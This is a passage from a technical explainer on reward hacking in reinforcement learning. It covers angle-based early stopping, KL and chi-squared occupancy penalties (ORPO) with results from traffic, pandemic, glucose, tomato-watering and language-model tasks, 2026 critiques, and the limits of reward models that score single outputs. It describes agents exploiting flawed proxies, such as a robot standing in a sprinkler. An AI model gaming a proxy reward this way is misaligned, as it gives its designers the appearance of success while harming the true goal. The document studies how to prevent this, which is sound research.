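| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5/9, 4/9, 0 | 4.56 | 4.44 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 5 | 4 |

At first, training mainly takes probability away from the third action, which is the worst under both rewards. When that probability reaches zero, the path reaches an edge of the polytope. The proxy can then rise further only if the policy moves along the edge towards the first action, which lowers the true reward. This last stretch is reward hacking by the definition of Opryshko and colleagues, but not by that of Laidlaw and colleagues with the even policy as the base, because the final true reward of 4 is still above the even policy's 3.

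Karwowski and colleagues measure how much two rewards disagree by the angle between them, after removing any part that is the same for every policy. Here that means subtracting each reward's average, which leaves (2, 1, −3) and (1, 2, −3), about 22° apart. If the angle is below 90° and training starts inside the polytope, the first stretch of the path always raises the true reward. Each time the path hits a new face, it has to turn, possibly in a direction that lowers the true reward. The proxy reward gained per unit of distance also shrinks along the path, so the risk grows as training continues.

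This leads to an early-stopping rule. The designer supplies an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when

(gain in proxy reward)/(distance moved in visit frequencies) < sin θ × (length of the proxy vector)

If the gain per unit of distance is below this threshold, further training would lower at least one reward within the angle θ of the proxy. In the example, the proxy vector has length √14 = 3.74, so a limit of 22° gives a threshold of about 1.39. The gain per unit of distance is 3.74 on the first stretch and 0.71 along the edge, so training stops when it reaches the edge, where the true reward is 4.44. Because the rule has to allow for every reward within the limit, it can stop too early. If the proxy had been exactly right, stopping there would have lost 0.44 in reward.

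In 2023 experiments, Karwowski and colleagues drew random pairs of true and proxy rewards for grids, trees and randomly generated environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. Early stopping prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. Because the rewards were random, 19.3% doesn't estimate how often proxies written by people fail. Early stopping also requires the visit frequencies and a correct limit θ, and if the limit is too small, it no longer protects against a fall.

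### Small changes in action and large changes in outcome

Penalising differences in action probabilities is much easier than penalising differences in visit frequencies, because the agent already knows its action probabilities. However, the size of the penalty can be a poor guide to the size of the effect.

In the two-room example, suppose the reference policy is uniform and the new policy moves all of a2's probability to a1. The KL divergence between the action distributions is (2/3) ln 2 = 0.462 nats. The agent still ends in room X two-thirds of the time, so a penalty on changes in room visit frequencies would be zero.

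Suppose a robot works for up to 100 steps and has a small chance at each step of an irreversible exit, such as driving off a ledge. The reference policy exits with probability 0.001 per step and the new policy with probability 0.01. The divergence is only 0.014 nats per step, about 1/33 of the divergence for the harmless change between a1 and a2, but the share of episodes that end in an exit rises from about 10% to 63%.

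Laidlaw and colleagues observed this kind of accumulation in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. One trained policy usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy, yet it led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

They also prove that, for a wide family of divergences that includes KL, a penalty on the average divergence per step can't guarantee that the true reward won't fall. In their example, the agent has a small chance per step, 1 − γ, of leaving a good state for a bad one, and the new policy doubles that chance (from 1% to 2% when γ = 0.99). The share of time spent in the good state rather than the bad one falls from a half to about a third. As γ approaches 1, the average penalty per step shrinks towards zero, but the loss of time in the good state doesn't shrink. If the proxy reward is higher in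 the bad state, the new policy then scores higher on the penalised goal.

### What a trajectory-level penalty still guarantees

Adding up the divergence over an episode, without averaging, avoids this particular failure. The data-processing inequality is a general result of information theory that the KL divergence between two distributions can't increase when we discard or summarise information. Whether the robot exited is a summary of its trajectory, so

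KL(exit outcomes) ≤ KL(trajectories)

In the robot example, the divergence between trajectories is 0.892 nats. This is less than 100 × 0.014 because the robot stops making choices once it has exited. The divergence between the exit outcomes is 0.871 nats, just under the 0.892 upper bound. If a developer allowed only 0.1 nats for the whole trajectory, no policy could exit more than about 25% of the time, but allowing 0.1 nats per step would rule out almost nothing.

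The same argument applies to visit frequencies. If we stop the process after each step with probability 1 − γ, as in the first section, the state-action pair where it stops summarizes the trajectory so far. The KL divergence between two occupancy measures is therefore at most Σₜ γᵗ E[KL(π(·|sₜ)‖π₀(·|sₜ))]. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict this bound, because they multiply the sum by 1 − γ and fix the strength of the penalty before choosing the environment.

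The inequality limits how far the outcomes can move but not which way. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) likewise notes that a KL penalty on a language model bounds the size of a change but not its direction. For the robot, removing exits entirely produces a divergence of 0.1 nats, the same as raising them to 25%. A large trajectory divergence also doesn't imply a large change in outcomes, since it may reflect harmless differences, like the swap between a1 and a2.

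For a language model that writes a single response, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the discounted sum of action divergences equals the KL divergence between occupancy measures, so the two KL penalties are the same. They are equal because exactly one sequence of tokens leads to each text, as with the entropies of trajectories and outcomes earlier. The result generally doesn't cover a language model that uses tools or talks to a person, because the replies it gets can vary.

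### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues look for a penalty that guarantees something about the true reward. They assume the proxy reward has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. The two rewards can differ by any amount on pairs that the base policy rarely or never visits, which is where reward hacking tends to happen. A reward model trained on samples from the base policy satisfies this assumption if it is reasonably accurate on such samples.

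Their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence between the new visit frequencies d and the base frequencies d₀:

χ²(d‖d₀) = Σ (d(s, a) − d₀(s, a))²/d₀(s, a)

The proof is short. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and call the results Z̃ for the proxy and Z for the true reward. Since their correlation is r, the variance of Z̃ − rZ under the base policy is 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation σ under the base policy can't average more than σ√χ² under the new one. Applying this to Z̃ − rZ and rearranging gives

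true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

with both gains in standard deviations. The bound requires that the new policy never visits a pair that the base policy never visits.

The proxy gain can't exceed √χ², by the same inequality. The bound therefore guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain is more than √(1 − r²) of this maximum. This fraction is 60% for r = 0.8 but 92% for r = 0.4, so with a weak proxy, the policy must come close to the maximum before the bound guarantees any improvement.

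The bound suggests maximising

expected proxy reward − λ√χ²(d‖d₀), with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. In the three-action example, with the even policy as the base, r is 13/14. The best policy for this objective chooses the first action 67% of the time and the second 33% of the time, for a true reward of 4.33, compared with 4 for maximising the proxy alone. This is a distribution-level goal, and its optimum is random. It is also concave in the visit frequencies, so the methods for convex MDPs apply.

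The method, called occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), trains a classifier to tell the current policy's visits from the base policy's, much as GAIL does with an expert's. The classifier's output is used to estimate the ratio d(s, a)/d₀(s, a). The agent then trains with PPO on the proxy reward minus λ/√χ² times this ratio. Apart from a constant, this penalised reward is the pseudo-reward for the objective, and ORPO updates it as the policy changes.

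Chi-squared divergence penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. If a behaviour's frequency rises from one in a million under the base policy to 1% under the new one, the KL divergence is 0.08 nats, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on the highway and diabetes simulators and three other tasks. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns. In a gridworld, a robot had to water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler that made all the tomatoes look watered. In a language-model task, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in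 thousands.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State-action visits, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
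| State-action visits, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| State visits, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the base policy. Penalising state-action visits beat penalising actions in all four environments where the two differ. In the glucose environment, the chi-squared penalty on state-action visits achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward, while the action penalties achieved none. In the pandemic simulator, the same penalty achieved only about 11%. Penalising state visits alone was worse than penalising actions in the traffic simulator.

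This is good evidence that penalties on visit frequencies can prevent severe reward hacking. It is weaker evidence about what a developer would achieve in practice, because the researchers chose each penalty strength using the true reward.

### Tests and objections from 2026

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reran ORPO in the same five environments and found that the original program gave its classifier too few updates to estimate the visit ratios well. The trained policies still visited some state-action pairs that the base policy never reached, where the bound doesn't apply. Training the classifier for longer greatly reduced these visits and improved the worst-case results. In the traffic and pandemic simulators, ORPO still did better than the base policy on average across many sampled possible true rewards.

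Liu and colleagues propose maximising the lowest true reward consistent with the correlation r. With the proxy in standard deviations, this means maximising

r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

The last square root measures only movement that doesn't increase the proxy reward, so a policy is not penalized for moving straight in the proxy's direction. In the three-action example, the best policy is the early-stopping point, with a true reward of 4.44. The two agree because the correlation r is the cosine of the angle between the two rescaled rewards, and Karwowski and colleagues had already derived a worst-case objective of the same form from that angle.

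In the experiments, the new method had better worst-case returns than ORPO, as expected, because it optimises them directly. Its higher average return and lower variance over 1,000 sampled rewards at most correlation levels are more informative. The designer still has to choose r without knowing the true reward, and neither method guarantees anything about behaviour outside the base policy's experience.

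Another objection, from Opryshko and colleagues, is that a penalty strong enough to stop hacking may also stop useful learning. In each of four gridworlds, they compared a safe policy, a hacking policy and one trained on the true reward. Suppose that, compared with the safe policy, the true-reward policy earns 2 more proxy reward at a divergence of 4, and the hacking policy earns 10 more at a divergence of 8. The penalty weight must be below 2/4 = 0.5 for the true-reward policy to beat the safe one, but above (10 − 2)/(8 − 4) = 2 for it to beat the hacking one, so no weight lets it beat both.

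They checked ten training runs per gridworld, using two divergences and two ways of making the policies random. In one gridworld, no run had a suitable weight under any combination of these. In another, between 40% and 100% of runs did, depending on the combination. These results are evidence against using the penalty to find the best policy, but not against using it to avoid doing worse than the base policy, which is all that Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees. They also considered only three policies, and the best policy under the penalty could be a fourth that improves somewhat on the safe one.

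Their own method predicts how the agent would behave after training with and without each new experience. It discards the experience if the agent's current estimate of return is lower for the behavior that results from training on it. The method performed about as well as training on the true reward in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. It doesn't need a safe policy, but it needs initial data without hacking. In the gridworlds, this data came from versions that offered no opportunity to hack.

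*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise argues that a KL penalty limits how much a policy can learn, and instead steers updates towards regions where the proxy reward is accurate. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, penalising the size of the reward's gradient controls how sensitive the score is to the model's parameters, not whether the answers are correct.

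### Reward models that score one output at a time

All these methods assume that the true reward is unknown but fixed. If the designer's goal is about the distribution, learning the reward from people doesn't solve the problem. Subramani and colleagues point out that many reward-learning methods assume a Markov reward, because they train a model that takes one transition and outputs one number. Similarly, reward models for language models usually score one response to one prompt.

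Suppose people compare batches of episodes from the two-room example and always prefer an evenly split batch to one that ends only in X or only in Y. A model that scores single episodes can't represent this preference, because the even batch gets the average of its scores for X and Y. If the two comparisons are equally common, the best fit under the usual logistic model of preferences gives both rooms the same score. The model then gives each batch in a comparison a probability of 1/2 of being preferred, and more labels wouldn't improve it. If people compare only single episodes, their answers can't show that they prefer an even split.

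Imitation methods such as GAIL learn part of a distribution-level goal from data. The expert's demonstrations supply the target frequencies, but the designer still chooses how to measure the agent's distance from them. These methods work only if someone can demonstrate the right frequencies.

A reward model could also score several outputs together. Suppose it scores a pair of episodes 1 if they end in different rooms and 0 if they end in the same room. A policy that goes to Y with probability y then has an average score of 2y(1 − y), which is highest at the even split. Such a model can fit the preferences above perfectly. Other scores for the pairs XX, XY and YY can put the maximum at any mixture of the two rooms. Labelers would have to judge sets of outputs instead of single ones, and more complicated goals might need larger sets.
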